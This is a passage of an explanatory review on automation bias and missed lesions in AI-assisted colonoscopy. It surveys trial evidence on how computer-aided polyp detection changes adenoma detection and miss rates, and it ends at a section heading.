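# Automation Bias and Missed Lesions in AI-Assisted Endoscopy

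## What does the AI show, and what kinds of error can follow?

Computer-aided detection (CADe) is software that analyses the live picture from an endoscope (a flexible tube with a camera at its tip) and draws a box around tissue that may be a polyp or an early cancer. Most research on it concerns colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel. The doctor still steers the camera, watches the screen and decides what to remove. The software's value therefore depends on what the doctor does both when a box appears and during the long stretches when there is none.

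Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. An endoscopist, the doctor who performs the examination, might remove healthy tissue because the AI drew a box over it, or overlook a polyp because the AI didn't mark it. Endoscopists can also give the output too little weight and dismiss a box that correctly marks a polyp.

### The examination

The endoscopist first pushes the tube in through the anus as far as the caecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins, and confirms the position by finding the valve from the small bowel and the opening of the appendix. Most of the searching happens as the endoscopist slowly withdraws the tube, rinsing off residue, looking behind the folds of the bowel wall, and cutting or pinching off polyps. A pathologist must then examine the removed tissue under a microscope to establish whether a polyp was an adenoma, a benign growth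 that can become cancer.

Endoscopists have to search many images in a short time. In *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial*, Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues (2020) required at least six minutes of inspection, excluding time spent on washing and polyp removal, and the endoscopists took about seven. They estimate that a whole colonoscopy produces about 50,000 video frames, and a given polyp may be recognisable in only a few.

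### Why a missed adenoma matters

About 80 to 85% of colorectal cancers grow from adenomas, according to *Real-time colorectal polyp detection using a novel computer-aided detection system (CADe)*. Most of the others develop by a different path, which usually starts with a sessile serrated lesion, a flat, pale growth that people and software both miss easily. Removing either kind of growth prevents it from becoming cancer. Doctors use the term interval cancer for a cancer that appears in the years after a colonoscopy that found none. *Development and validation of a prediction model for adenoma detection* attributes roughly 50 to 60% of interval cancers to missed lesions and gives incomplete removal and new tumours as the other explanations.

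The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, followed the patients of 136 gastroenterologists in California for up to ten years. The doctors' ADRs ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients developed 9.8 interval cancers per 10,000 person-years if their doctor's ADR was in the lowest fifth, compared with 4.8 if it was in the highest. Each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer and a 5% lower risk of fatal interval cancer. Schottinger, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Physician Adenoma Detection Rates with Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer*, found the same 3% and 5% associations among 383 doctors and more than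 735,000 patients.

Both studies compare doctors with one another, and a doctor who finds many adenomas may also remove them more completely or insist on a cleaner bowel. *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* (Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to software because it examines what happens when a doctor's ADR rises. It tracked 789 doctors in a national screening programme in Poland. Among doctors who began with an ADR below 26%, patients of those who improved had 31.8 cancers per 100,000 person-years, compared with 40.7 for patients of those who did not. Among doctors who began above 26%, there was no visible difference between the two groups (23.4 and 22.5), but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a benefit of several cases per 100,000 person-years.

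This study is also observational, and none of the three tested whether a rise in ADR from software lowers cancer risk as much as a rise from a more careful doctor. Misawa, Kudo and Mori (2025), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Practice in Japan*, list the effect of AI on cancer prevention among the unanswered questions.

### Two ways to miss a polyp

In an exposure failure, the polyp never comes into view. *Computer-Aided Colon Polyp Detection on High Resolution Colonoscopy Using Transfer Learning Techniques* lists three causes: stool covers the polyp, the bowel is not inflated enough, or the polyp sits behind a fold. In a recognition failure, the polyp is on the screen but nobody recognises it.

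CADe can only help the endoscopist recognize polyps that are in view. The software receives the same picture as the endoscopist, so it can't detect a polyp hidden behind a fold. If it marks nothing in a poorly washed stretch of bowel, there may still be a polyp under the stool. The endoscopist is still responsible for good technique with the endoscope.

Recognition failures take more than one form. Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, showed still images containing 25 hard-to-see polyps to seven trainees and four medical students while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Participants studied each image for 12 seconds and then marked anything suspicious. In 34.4% of the misses, the participant's gaze never settled on the polyp, while in the other 65.6% the participant looked straight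 at it but didn't mark it. Among the trainees, 73% of misses were of this second kind.

These were beginners looking at photographs outside a clinic, so the proportions may not hold for experienced endoscopists in a live examination. The split still matters because a box can draw a doctor's eyes to a spot they haven't looked at, but changing their judgement is harder if they have already looked there and seen nothing wrong.

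### From video frame to box

A CADe system uses a neural network, a program that developers have adjusted on thousands of labelled images until its output matches the labels. It analyses the video frame by frame and calculates how likely it is that some part of the picture shows a polyp. *Computer aided detection for laterally spreading tumors and sessile serrated adenomas* describes EndoScreener, from Shanghai Wision AI, which computes a probability for each pixel and draws hollow blue boxes around the likely areas. The Korean system SmartEndo instead proposes whole boxes and gives each one a probability. A green box appears and an alarm sounds when the probability is above 0.5, according to Ham, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*.

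That cut-off is called the threshold, and the display doesn't show how far a score falls above or below it. With a display like SmartEndo's, a score of 0.49 leaves the screen empty, while 0.51 produces the same green box as 0.99. When the screen is empty, the doctor cannot tell whether the score was just below the threshold or close to zero. Developers can lower the threshold to catch more polyps, but the system then marks more normal tissue too, and raising it does the reverse. Campion, O'Connor and Lahiff (2024), in *Human-artificial intelligence interaction in gastrointestinal endoscopy*, note the same trade-off when they discuss how to reduce the number of alarms. Folds, bowel contents and other harmless things can set off many alarms in one examination. Their other suggestions include more accurate networks, filters that suppress false alarms, and a longer delay before a box appears,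 so that detections lasting less than a second never reach the screen.

A mark is a box or any equivalent signal from the AI. It is correct if a lesion is there and false if not. Silence means there is no mark, whether or not a lesion is on the screen.

How much a doctor can infer from the absence of a mark depends on the polyp. On colonoscopy videos used for validation, EndoScreener marked every polyp at some point, but it detected the polyp in only about 92% of the individual images that contained one. A small polyp that is on screen for only a second can therefore go unmarked. Ahmad and colleagues tested a different network on video clips of 39 subtle polyps, chosen because expert endoscopists had nearly missed them. The network found 79.5% of them, far more than the trainees (30.0%) or the students (15.4%), but it still missed about one in five.

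Speed is a smaller problem. Repici and colleagues measured a processing delay of about 1.5 milliseconds for GI Genius, a CADe system sold by Medtronic, which is too short for any user to notice. The delay between a lesion appearing on the screen and the software recognising it is typically as short as 0.2 seconds in current systems, according to Campion and colleagues. The doctor then needs more time to register the signal.

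The doctor then decides whether to look closer, rinse the spot, remove the tissue, or move on. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for GI Genius* requires the labelling to state that the device does not diagnose lesions or replace clinical decision-making.

Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) is separate software that predicts the probable type of a visible lesion. The system in *A novel AI device for real-time optical characterization of colorectal polyps* classifies each detected polyp in each frame as "adenoma" or "non-adenoma". A second network scores how clearly the frame shows the polyp, because blurred frames would otherwise disrupt the analysis across frames. CADx influences what the doctor does with a lesion already found, whereas CADe influences where the doctor looks. Unlike a CADe error, a wrong CADx label can therefore lead a doctor to leave an adenoma in place after seeing it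 clearly.

### Eight cases

With CADe running, any spot on the screen either contains a lesion or does not, the software either marks it or does not, and the doctor either acts or does not, which gives eight combinations. Acting means treating the spot as a lesion, normally by removing or sampling it; a second look does not count.

| On the screen | Software | Doctor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
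| Lesion | Mark | Acts | Lesion found, perhaps thanks to the mark |
| Lesion | Mark | Does not act | Lesion missed: under-reliance |
| Lesion | Silence | Acts | Lesion found by the doctor alone |
| Lesion | Silence | Does not act | Lesion missed: omission error, if the silence caused the miss |
| No lesion | Mark | Acts | Needless removal: commission error, if the mark prompted it |
| No lesion | Mark | Does not act | False mark correctly dismissed, at the cost of some time |
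| No lesion | Silence | Acts | The doctor's own false alarm |
| No lesion | Silence | Does not act | Normal bowel, correctly passed over |

Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, occurs when the doctor discounts correct output. Psychologists also study it under the name algorithm aversion. The table has no row for exposure failures because it covers only what reaches the screen.

The two "ifs" in the table are the main difficulty in this field, because endoscopists missed polyps and removed harmless tissue before there was any software. A polyp that both the network and the doctor overlooked may have been hard to see, and the doctor might have missed it with the system off, so nobody can tell from one such miss whether it was an omission error. To show that the system's silence causes misses, a researcher has to compare endoscopists with and without the aid on the same lesions.

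The term automation bias comes from aviation research on highly automated cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, used it for the omission and commission errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of searching for information themselves. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response. Some students had an automated monitor that announced the events but failed to announce six of them. These students missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students who had never had a monitor missed 0.18.

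Students still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall with the monitor (88.67) than without it (83.68). An aid can cause omission errors and still improve its users' overall performance, and a trial that counts only total detections would not reveal those errors. These results don't show how large the effect is in endoscopy, because students watching gauges are doing a very different task from doctors steering a camera through a bowel.

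### Less effort now, or less skill later

Suppose an endoscopist who works with CADe starts to miss polyps that the software does not mark. One explanation is reduced vigilance, where the doctor scans the screen less thoroughly because the software seems likely to catch any polyps. Campion and colleagues call this automation complacency. The doctor still has the ability to spot these polyps and could use it again at once by making the effort.

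Deskilling is a lasting loss of unaided ability after a period of working with AI. A doctor who has lost the habit of searching, or the ability to notice a faint change in surface texture, will do worse with the AI switched off, even when trying hard.

To study vigilance, researchers can watch what doctors do while the system is running, for instance with eye tracking or with lesions that the software deliberately leaves unmarked. To study deskilling, they need to measure doctors' unaided performance before and after a period of using AI. Endoscopists in Poland found fewer adenomas without AI after their centres had introduced it, but a drop like this has more than one possible explanation. The doctors may have lost skill, or they may merely have put less effort into examinations that now felt second-rate. A reminder might restore attention within the same examination, but lost skill would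 take practice to rebuild.

### What the measures count

Nearly every trial of CADe reports at least one of three figures. The first is the ADR. An endoscopist who examines 100 people and finds at least one adenoma in 30 of them has an ADR of 30%. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* gives the current minimum standards as 25% in Europe and 35% in the United States.

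The ADR measures only whether a doctor finds at least one adenoma in each patient, so a doctor who finds one and then relaxes scores the same as a doctor who goes on to find four more. The ADR also depends on the patients. Historically, doctors calculated it from screening examinations alone, as GI & Hepatology News' *Expert weighs in on ADR-A as a colonoscopy quality metric* explains, but trials often include other patients. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, 30% of the participants had come because of a positive stool test, a group in which any doctor will find more adenomas. If the ADR is 40% in one study and 30% in another, the difference may therefore have little to do with the doctors. The Repici trial also left sessile serrated lesions out of its ADR, so software could get better or worse at finding those without changing the figure.

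Adenomas per colonoscopy (APC) corrects the first of these faults by dividing the total number of adenomas found by the number of examinations. Suppose 20 of the 30 imaginary patients had one adenoma each and the other 10 had three each. That makes 50 adenomas in 100 examinations, or an APC of 0.50. A colleague who found a single adenoma in each of 30 patients out of 100 would have the same ADR but an APC of 0.30. However, APC counts a two-millimetre adenoma the same as a two-centimetre one, so it can rise because of tiny growths that might never have done harm. A few patients with many adenomas can also raise the average.

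Neither figure measures how many adenomas the doctor missed. For that, researchers use the adenoma miss rate, which requires two examinations of the same patient, one straight after the other. If the first examinations in a group of patients find 40 adenomas and the second find 10 more, the miss rate is 10 divided by 50, or 20%. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports miss rates of 20 to 26% in routine practice. Doctors miss small adenomas much more often than large ones. *Real-time colorectal polyp detection* gives miss rates of 2 to 6% for adenomas over 10 millimetres and 26 to 28% for those of 5 millimetres or less.

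The measured miss rate leaves out adenomas missed in both examinations, so the true rate is higher. It also doesn't distinguish failures of exposure from failures of recognition. The second examination may find an adenoma because the endoscopist noticed something that had been in plain view the first time, or because the endoscope happened to take a slightly different path around a fold.

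## How much do AI prompts change what endoscopists find?

In randomised trials, endoscopists find an adenoma in about eight more patients per hundred when CADe is running. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that in a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 of these trials by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, the ADR was 36.7% in the control groups and 44.7% in the CADe groups. Adenomas per colonoscopy rose from 0.78 to 0.98, or about one extra adenoma in every five examinations. A 2023 meta-analysis of 21 trials found similar ADRs of 35.9% and 44.0%, according to the American College of Physicians' summary, *Studies show mixed results for artificial intelligence during colonoscopies* (2023).

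The estimate is stable, but the trials behind it have weaknesses. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* that Soleymanjahi's team rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The reasons were a serious risk of bias, inconsistent results across trials, and signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

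Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients and estimated the effect of each product separately. The estimates were most precise for ENDO-AID, CADEYE and GI Genius, which raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 26%, 18% and 15% in relative terms. For a clinic that finds adenomas in 25% of its patients, a 15% relative rise means an ADR of about 29%, or one extra patient with a detected adenoma for every 27 examinations. The products' uncertainty ranges overlap too much to say which is best.

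Shinozaki and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on particular trials. In 29 of the 48 trials, at least one author had a tie to a manufacturer, such as research funding or a loaned device. Without those trials, CADEYE and GI Genius still showed a clear benefit and the other products did not. When the team kept only multicentre trials, only GI Genius still had a statistically significant benefit. Most of the estimates still favoured the software, and dropping trials makes every estimate less precise, so the lost significance doesn't mean that the benefit disappeared.

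Results vary widely between trials. By Shinozaki and colleagues' counts, the group with CADe had the higher ADR in 42 of the 48 trials, but the difference ranged from a gain of about 15 percentage points to a loss of about 11.

### A trial with a sham system

In most of these trials, the endoscopist knew whether the software was on. A doctor who likes the new tool may search harder while using it, so the software's prompts may not account for all the extra adenomas found. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues ran a double-blind trial in China, published in 2020, that randomly assigned patients to a real CADe system or a sham one. An observer watched the output on a second monitor hidden from the endoscopist and reported the alerts to the endoscopist, who did not know which system was running.

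Shinozaki and colleagues report that endoscopists found adenomas in 165 of 484 patients (34%) with the real system and in 134 of 478 (28%) with the sham. Enthusiasm for AI can't easily explain this six-point gain, since the comparison group used a sham system. However, the trial took place at a single centre, and an observer spoke up about the alerts instead of a box appearing on the main screen. The trial is good evidence that the software supplies useful information, but weaker evidence about how doctors respond to the usual display.

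COLO-DETECT tested the usual display, using GI Genius software, in 2,032 patients at 12 National Health Service hospitals in England. The colonoscopists knew when the software was on, but the pathologists who examined the tissue did not. The adenoma detection rate was 48.4% without the software and 56.6% with it, and adenomas per procedure rose from 1.21 to 1.56, according to MDedge's *AI-Aided Colonoscopy’s ‘Intelligent’ Module Ups Polyp Detection*. Medtronic, which sells GI Genius, supported the trial.

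### Which lesions account for the gain

Nearly all the additional adenomas found with CADe are tiny. Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*, studied 1,009 Italian patients who had tested positive for hidden blood in the stool. Endoscopists removed 922 adenomas from the CADe group and 675 from the control group, which was almost the same size. Of the 247 extra adenomas, 238 were in the smallest size class, up to about 5 millimetres.

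*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Bräuner, Bielik and colleagues, 2025), a Danish trial, had a similar result. Endoscopists found 413 adenomas of 1 to 5 millimetres with GI Genius and 323 without it. They found 63 adenomas of 10 millimetres or more with it and 61 without it.

Doctors worry most about advanced adenomas, which are at least 10 millimetres across or look more dangerous under the microscope. Spada and colleagues made these their main outcome and found them in 21.3% of patients examined with CADe and 20.5% of those examined without it. The Spanish CADILLAC trial, with 3,213 patients who also had positive stool tests, counted advanced adenomas and cancers together. ACP reports rates of 34.8% with CADe and 34.6% without, even though endoscopists using CADe found more lesions of 5 millimetres or less.

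CADe can do little to improve detection of advanced adenomas because endoscopists already miss few of them. Spada and colleagues cite a miss rate of 9%. If CADe had prevented every miss, the detection rate in their trial would have risen from 20.5% to roughly 22.5%. A trial of about 1,000 patients can't reliably detect a two-point difference. CADILLAC was more informative. Its confidence interval ran from an 8% relative decrease to a 10% relative increase, which is about the increase that perfect detection would produce.

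These two trials enrolled people with positive stool tests, who have more advanced adenomas than the general population and whose doctors may be especially alert. Spada and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of broader groups of patients in which CADe did improve detection of advanced growths. In *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, an editorial on the Italian trial, Puig and Pellisé (2026) note that small adenomas carry little short-term risk and that finding more of them leads to more follow-up colonoscopies. Calafiore (2026) writes in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that a large European trial now under way should show whether CADe reduces cancer and deaths from it.

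The results for sessile serrated lesions conflict. In the pooled analysis by Shinozaki and colleagues, ENDO-AID raised the share of patients found to have one by 36% and GI Genius by 25%, while the estimate for CADEYE was inconclusive. Detection also rose with GI Genius in COLO-DETECT. But Spada and colleagues, using the same product, found serrated lesions in 18% of patients in both groups.

Some trials have found more serrated lesions with CADe without finding more adenomas. In a trial of 1,399 people summarised in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the ADR was 54.7% with CADe and 53.9% without, while the serrated lesion detection rate was 9.0% with CADe and 6.0% without. The serrated lesion rate did not rise among endoscopists who had done at least 10,000 colonoscopies. Rath, Spada and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, report the same pattern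 from seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. The ADRs were nearly identical (38.4% and 37.7%), but endoscopists found 0.30 serrated lesions per colonoscopy with CADe, compared with 0.19 without.

### Two examinations of the same patient

Researchers measure the adenoma miss rate in tandem trials, in which each patient has two examinations, one with CADe and one without, in random order. If the software helps, the first examination should miss fewer adenomas when CADe is on. In the tandem trials that Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled, the miss rate was 16.1% when CADe came first and 35.3% when standard colonoscopy came first.

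Four trials supplied much of the early evidence. Wang and colleagues (2020) ran theirs in China, Kamba and colleagues (2021) in Japan, and Glissen Brown and colleagues (2022) in the United States. Wallace and colleagues (2022) examined 230 people at eight centres in Italy, Britain and the United States, according to TRT World's *Artificial intelligence excels at catching pre-cancerous cells*. The ADRs in the table come from the patient counts in Shinozaki and colleagues' list and cover only the first examination.

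| Trial | Miss rate, CADe first | Miss rate, standard first | First-examination ADR, CADe | First-examination ADR, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 13.9% | 40.0% | 34.8% | 26.5% |
| Kamba | 13.8% | 36.7% | 64.5% | 53.4% |
| Glissen Brown | 20.1% | 31.3% | 50.4% | 43.6% |
| Wallace | 15.5% | 32.4% | 62.1% | 61.4% |

CADe appears to help more when measured by miss rate than by ADR, especially in the Wallace trial, where it halved the miss rate but barely changed the share of patients with an adenoma found at the first examination. This is partly because the ADR doesn't count any adenoma after the first in each patient. It is also because the miss rate depends on how thoroughly the doctor performs the second examination, and that doctor usually knows which method came first.

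Even if CADe had no effect, the doctor's expectations alone could make it appear to prevent misses. In a hypothetical trial with 100 adenomas in each group, the first examination finds 70 in both groups. In the group that started with standard colonoscopy, the doctor repeats the examination with CADe on, curious to see what it will find, and finds 24 of the remaining 30. The miss rate is 24 out of 94, or 26%. In the group that started with CADe, the doctor assumes it has already caught nearly everything, hurries through the second examination and finds only 15 more. The miss rate is 15 out of 85, or 18%.

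The imbalance would remain even if the doctor were completely unbiased. If CADe does help, the second examination is also more sensitive in the group that gets the software second, so it finds more of the lesions the first one missed.

The second examination cannot affect the ADR of the first, so the first examination's ADR is a useful check. Across the four trials combined, endoscopists found an adenoma at the first examination in 52% of patients with CADe and 45% without. This gain of about seven points is close to that in the ordinary trials, so biased second examinations do not fully explain the benefit in tandem trials. The halving of the miss rate is less trustworthy because it depends on the second examination.

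A more recent tandem trial, *Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System*, found no benefit in 240 patients from a screening programme, all examined by experts. The miss rate was 21.3% with the software and 18.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts took more than 13 minutes on average to withdraw the endoscope the first time, about twice the six-minute minimum in several other trials.

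*Effect of a deep learning-based system on the miss rate of gastric neoplasms* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) used the same design in the stomach, randomising 1,812 patients at a hospital in Wuhan. When the examination with AI came first, it missed 3 of 49 gastric neoplasms (6.1%), a category that includes early cancers and precancerous growths. When the standard examination came first, it missed 12 of 44 (27.3%). The miss rate was lower with AI, as in the bowel, but the comparison rests on only 15 missed lesions and is open to the same bias in the second examination.

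### Results from routine practice

The benefit has been less clear outside randomised trials. Patel, Mori and colleagues (2024), in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, pooled eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients. The adenoma detection rate was 44% with computer-aided detection and 38% without. This gap is nearly as large as the one in the trials, but results varied so much between studies that the confidence interval ran from a 3% relative decrease to a 28% relative increase. The effect is therefore uncertain, but the result doesn't show that there is none.

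Ladabaum's group at Stanford University introduced GI Genius for three months and compared the results with examinations done without it. In *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (2023), the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it. The team sent the endoscopists no questionnaires before or during those months, to avoid influencing how they worked. Because the team did not randomly assign patients, differences between the groups could have hidden a small benefit.

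Lux and colleagues ran a randomised trial in five German private practices, the setting for most of the country's screening colonoscopies. Ten doctors, each with more than ten years of experience, examined 914 patients with or without EndoMind, an AI system that the University Hospital of Würzburg developed. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 34.5% with EndoMind and 32.9% without. EndoMind had performed about as well as commercial systems in an earlier comparison, so poor software is unlikely to explain the small difference.

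In the German trial, doctors also found nearly the same total number of adenomas with EndoMind (261) as without it (264), but the sizes differed. Doctors using EndoMind found more adenomas below 6 millimetres (193 compared with 162) and fewer larger ones. The boxes may have drawn their attention towards small growths, or the control group may have had more large adenomas. One trial of this size isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

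CADLY2, another randomised trial from 2026, tested CADEYE in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted detection and optical differentiation of colorectal lesions in Lynch syndrome*, Hüneburg, van Bokhorst and colleagues analysed 733 patients at nine specialist centres in four countries. The ADR was 33.8% with CADe and 30.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warned against taking this as proof that the two methods are equivalent, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*. They had designed the trial to detect superiority, and such a trial can miss a real difference.

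Other studies of ordinary care have been positive. In the Danish trial by Bräuner and colleagues, four hospitals alternated between two weeks with GI Genius and two weeks without. Among 795 patients, the ADR was 59.1% with the software and 46.6% without it, one of the larger gains on record. The trial did not assign patients at random, however, and the groups differed somewhat. More patients in the GI Genius group were returning for follow-up after earlier polyps (22% compared with 14%), and such patients tend to grow new ones. Adjusting for sex, other illnesses and the length of the procedure changed the result little.

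*A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* followed two surgeons and a family doctor at a rural American medical centre. Their combined ADR rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after the centre introduced CADe. The study had no control group, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the rise.

The strongest evidence from routine care comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which equipped randomly selected facilities with GI Genius between October 2022 and February 2023. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 of these facilities with 97 that did not yet have the devices, using records of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.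 The equipped facilities therefore gained 4.9 percentage points relative to the others.

This design avoids several problems of the earlier studies. A general change in patients or technique would have affected both groups of facilities, so it would have cancelled out in the comparison. The study was also large enough to measure a modest effect precisely. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher when the devices were available (confidence interval 15% to 28%).

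GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports no significant difference in cancer detection with the tool, or in the detection of sessile serrated lesions after adjustment. A difference in cancer detection would have been surprising, because most cancers are large enough for a doctor to see unaided and the benefit of removing adenomas takes years to appear. The researchers had no data on polyp size or advanced adenomas, so they couldn't check whether the extra adenomas were as small as those in the trials. Most of the patients were men.

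### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is statistical noise. The confidence interval for EndoMind's effect on the ADR runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 7.7, which includes the 4.9-point gain in the Veterans study. Lux and colleagues designed their trial to detect a nine-point gain, and they calculate that confirming an effect as small as the one they observed would take more than 6,000 patients per group. The intervals from CADLY2 and the trial of 1,399 people also include the Veterans result. These trials are evidence against a large benefit in their settings, but they are compatible with a modest one.

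Chance doesn't explain all the differences between trials. In a Japanese trial of the EndoBRAIN-EYE system, which Shinozaki and colleagues include, the adenoma detection rate was 51% with the software and 55% without. A standard confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the patient counts, runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 2, which excludes the Veterans figure.

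#### Skilled doctors have less to gain

Doctors who already find most adenomas leave fewer for the software to catch. The trials Shinozaki and colleagues list seem to fit this idea. The median gain was about 9 points in the ten trials with a control ADR below 25%, and between 1 and 2 points in the eight with a control ADR above 50%.

This comparison exaggerates the pattern, however. If a control group has an unusually high ADR by chance, the trial is counted among the high performers and its apparent gain shrinks. A high ADR can also reflect patients with many adenomas rather than skilled doctors. Eight of the ten trials at the low end took place in China, so they may differ from the others in more than skill.

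Comparing doctors within the same study is more informative, but the findings conflict. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, by Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), reports a trial of 1,356 people at hospitals in Taiwan with high ADRs. The overall ADR was about 59% with CADe and 53% without, while among less experienced doctors it was 58% and 48%, according to 趙 (2026), in *多花不到1分鐘！台大證實「AI輔助大腸鏡」提升腺瘤偵測率*. The four weakest performers in the German trial gained 5.9 points and the others 0.9, but both estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from each other. In Denmark, however, doctors and nurses who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies gained 12.6 points and the less experienced ones 11.3.

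The Veterans study, which had by far the most data on this question, found no relation between a doctor's starting ADR and the size of the gain. Even doctors who started above 65% improved, according to GI & Hepatology News, although Dominitz had expected weaker performers to benefit more.

Among doctors in the study who started below 40%, 55% reached that level after their facility received the devices. So did 20% of comparable doctors at facilities without them, some no doubt because an unlucky period had ended. Without the control facilities, similar improvements at facilities with the devices would have been attributed to the software.

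High skill may still explain some null results, especially at specialist centres. In CADLY2 the endoscopists averaged about 15 minutes withdrawing the endoscope, and Hüneburg suggests that such careful examinations left little room for improvement. But Spada and colleagues' endoscopists took 16 to 17 minutes and still raised their ADR by eight points, so experience and patience do not reliably cancel the benefit of AI prompts.

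#### Doctors who know they are in a trial

People often work more carefully when someone is watching. Lux and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists took longer and found more adenomas once they knew someone was timing them. Puig and Pellisé suggest that knowing they were being watched also raised endoscopists' performance in both groups of the Italian trial.

If doctors take the same extra care in both groups of a trial, CADe looks less useful, because the control group improves and leaves less for the software to add. Equal care therefore can't explain why trials show larger gains than routine practice. Doctors would have to try harder when the software is on, or less hard when it is off, and an unblinded doctor could do either without meaning to. Some researchers have proposed instead that control groups were weak because earlier use of AI had already reduced the doctors' unaided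 performance.

The sham-controlled trial by Wang and colleagues removed one of these problems, since the endoscopists didn't know whether the real software was running, but they did know they were in a study. Von Renteln and colleagues in Canada took the opposite approach in *Computer-Aided Adenoma Detection in Routine Colonoscopy: A Concealed Multicenter Randomized Trial*, a conference abstract published in *Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* in 2026.

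MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Real-time Adenoma Detection and Classification During Colonoscopies* describes a registered protocol that appears to belong to this trial. Staff at four Canadian centres randomly assign patients to a room with or without GI Genius, with a target of 1,596 patients. Nobody tells the endoscopists about the trial, and they may leave the software off. The researchers later collect the results from medical records.

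Concealing the trial from the doctors removes the effect of being watched and any wish to make the study succeed, and it prevents enthusiasts from volunteering. It does not remove their expectations about AI, since anyone in the equipped room can see the software's boxes. A gain in detection would be hard to attribute to doctors behaving differently because they were being studied. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the software might not have helped or the doctors might not have used it. Members of the trial team later interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026), which cites the trial but does not give its detection rates.

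#### Software left switched off

Trial protocols usually require doctors to keep the AI software running. In COLO-DETECT, it had to be active for at least the whole inspection phase. In routine care, doctors can turn it off, and most of the late-career endoscopists in the Canadian interviews had stopped using it. Barkun and colleagues propose that this freedom explains much of the gap between results in trials and in routine care.

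The proposal is plausible. The Veterans study counted every colonoscopy at an equipped facility and did not record whether the doctor used the device in each one. In the accompanying survey, about three-quarters of respondents said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. If doctors used it in 80% of all examinations and it made no difference in the rest, the 4.9-point average gain would correspond to about 6 points when the device was on. This is the same as the gain in the sham-controlled trial and not far below the 8 points in the meta-analyses.

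Non-use of the software is a poor explanation for null results in randomised trials such as EndoMind and CADLY2, because the researchers assigned it to particular patients. Non-use matters most in studies that measure what happens after a hospital buys a device.

#### Lesions that never came into view

Researchers have tested how much exposure failures limit the benefit of CADe by adding Endocuff Vision, a soft cuff on the tip of the endoscope that flattens the folds of the bowel. In the trials pooled in *Integration of Endocuff‐Assisted and Computer‐Aided Colonoscopy*, adding the cuff to CADe raised the ADR by 13% in relative terms (confidence interval 4% to 22%). It also increased detection by 0.15 adenomas per colonoscopy and slightly shortened withdrawal.

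Endoscopists using CADe alone were therefore still missing adenomas that better exposure would have revealed. This limits what the software can achieve, probably more so where doctors examine the bowel hastily or patients arrive with poorly cleaned bowels. It is less clear whether this explains the differences between studies, because null results have come both from the German practices, where the median inspection took about six and a half minutes, and from Lynch syndrome centres that spent more than twice as long.

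## Do endoscopists look less carefully when the AI is silent?

A higher ADR with CADe can hide omission errors if doctors search less carefully while the screen shows no marks. In one laboratory eye-tracking experiment, people's eyes moved less when the software was running, which gives some reason to suspect such a lapse. Whether doctors miss lesions as a result is much less clear and depends heavily on which lesions the software fails to mark.

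### The Würzburg experiment

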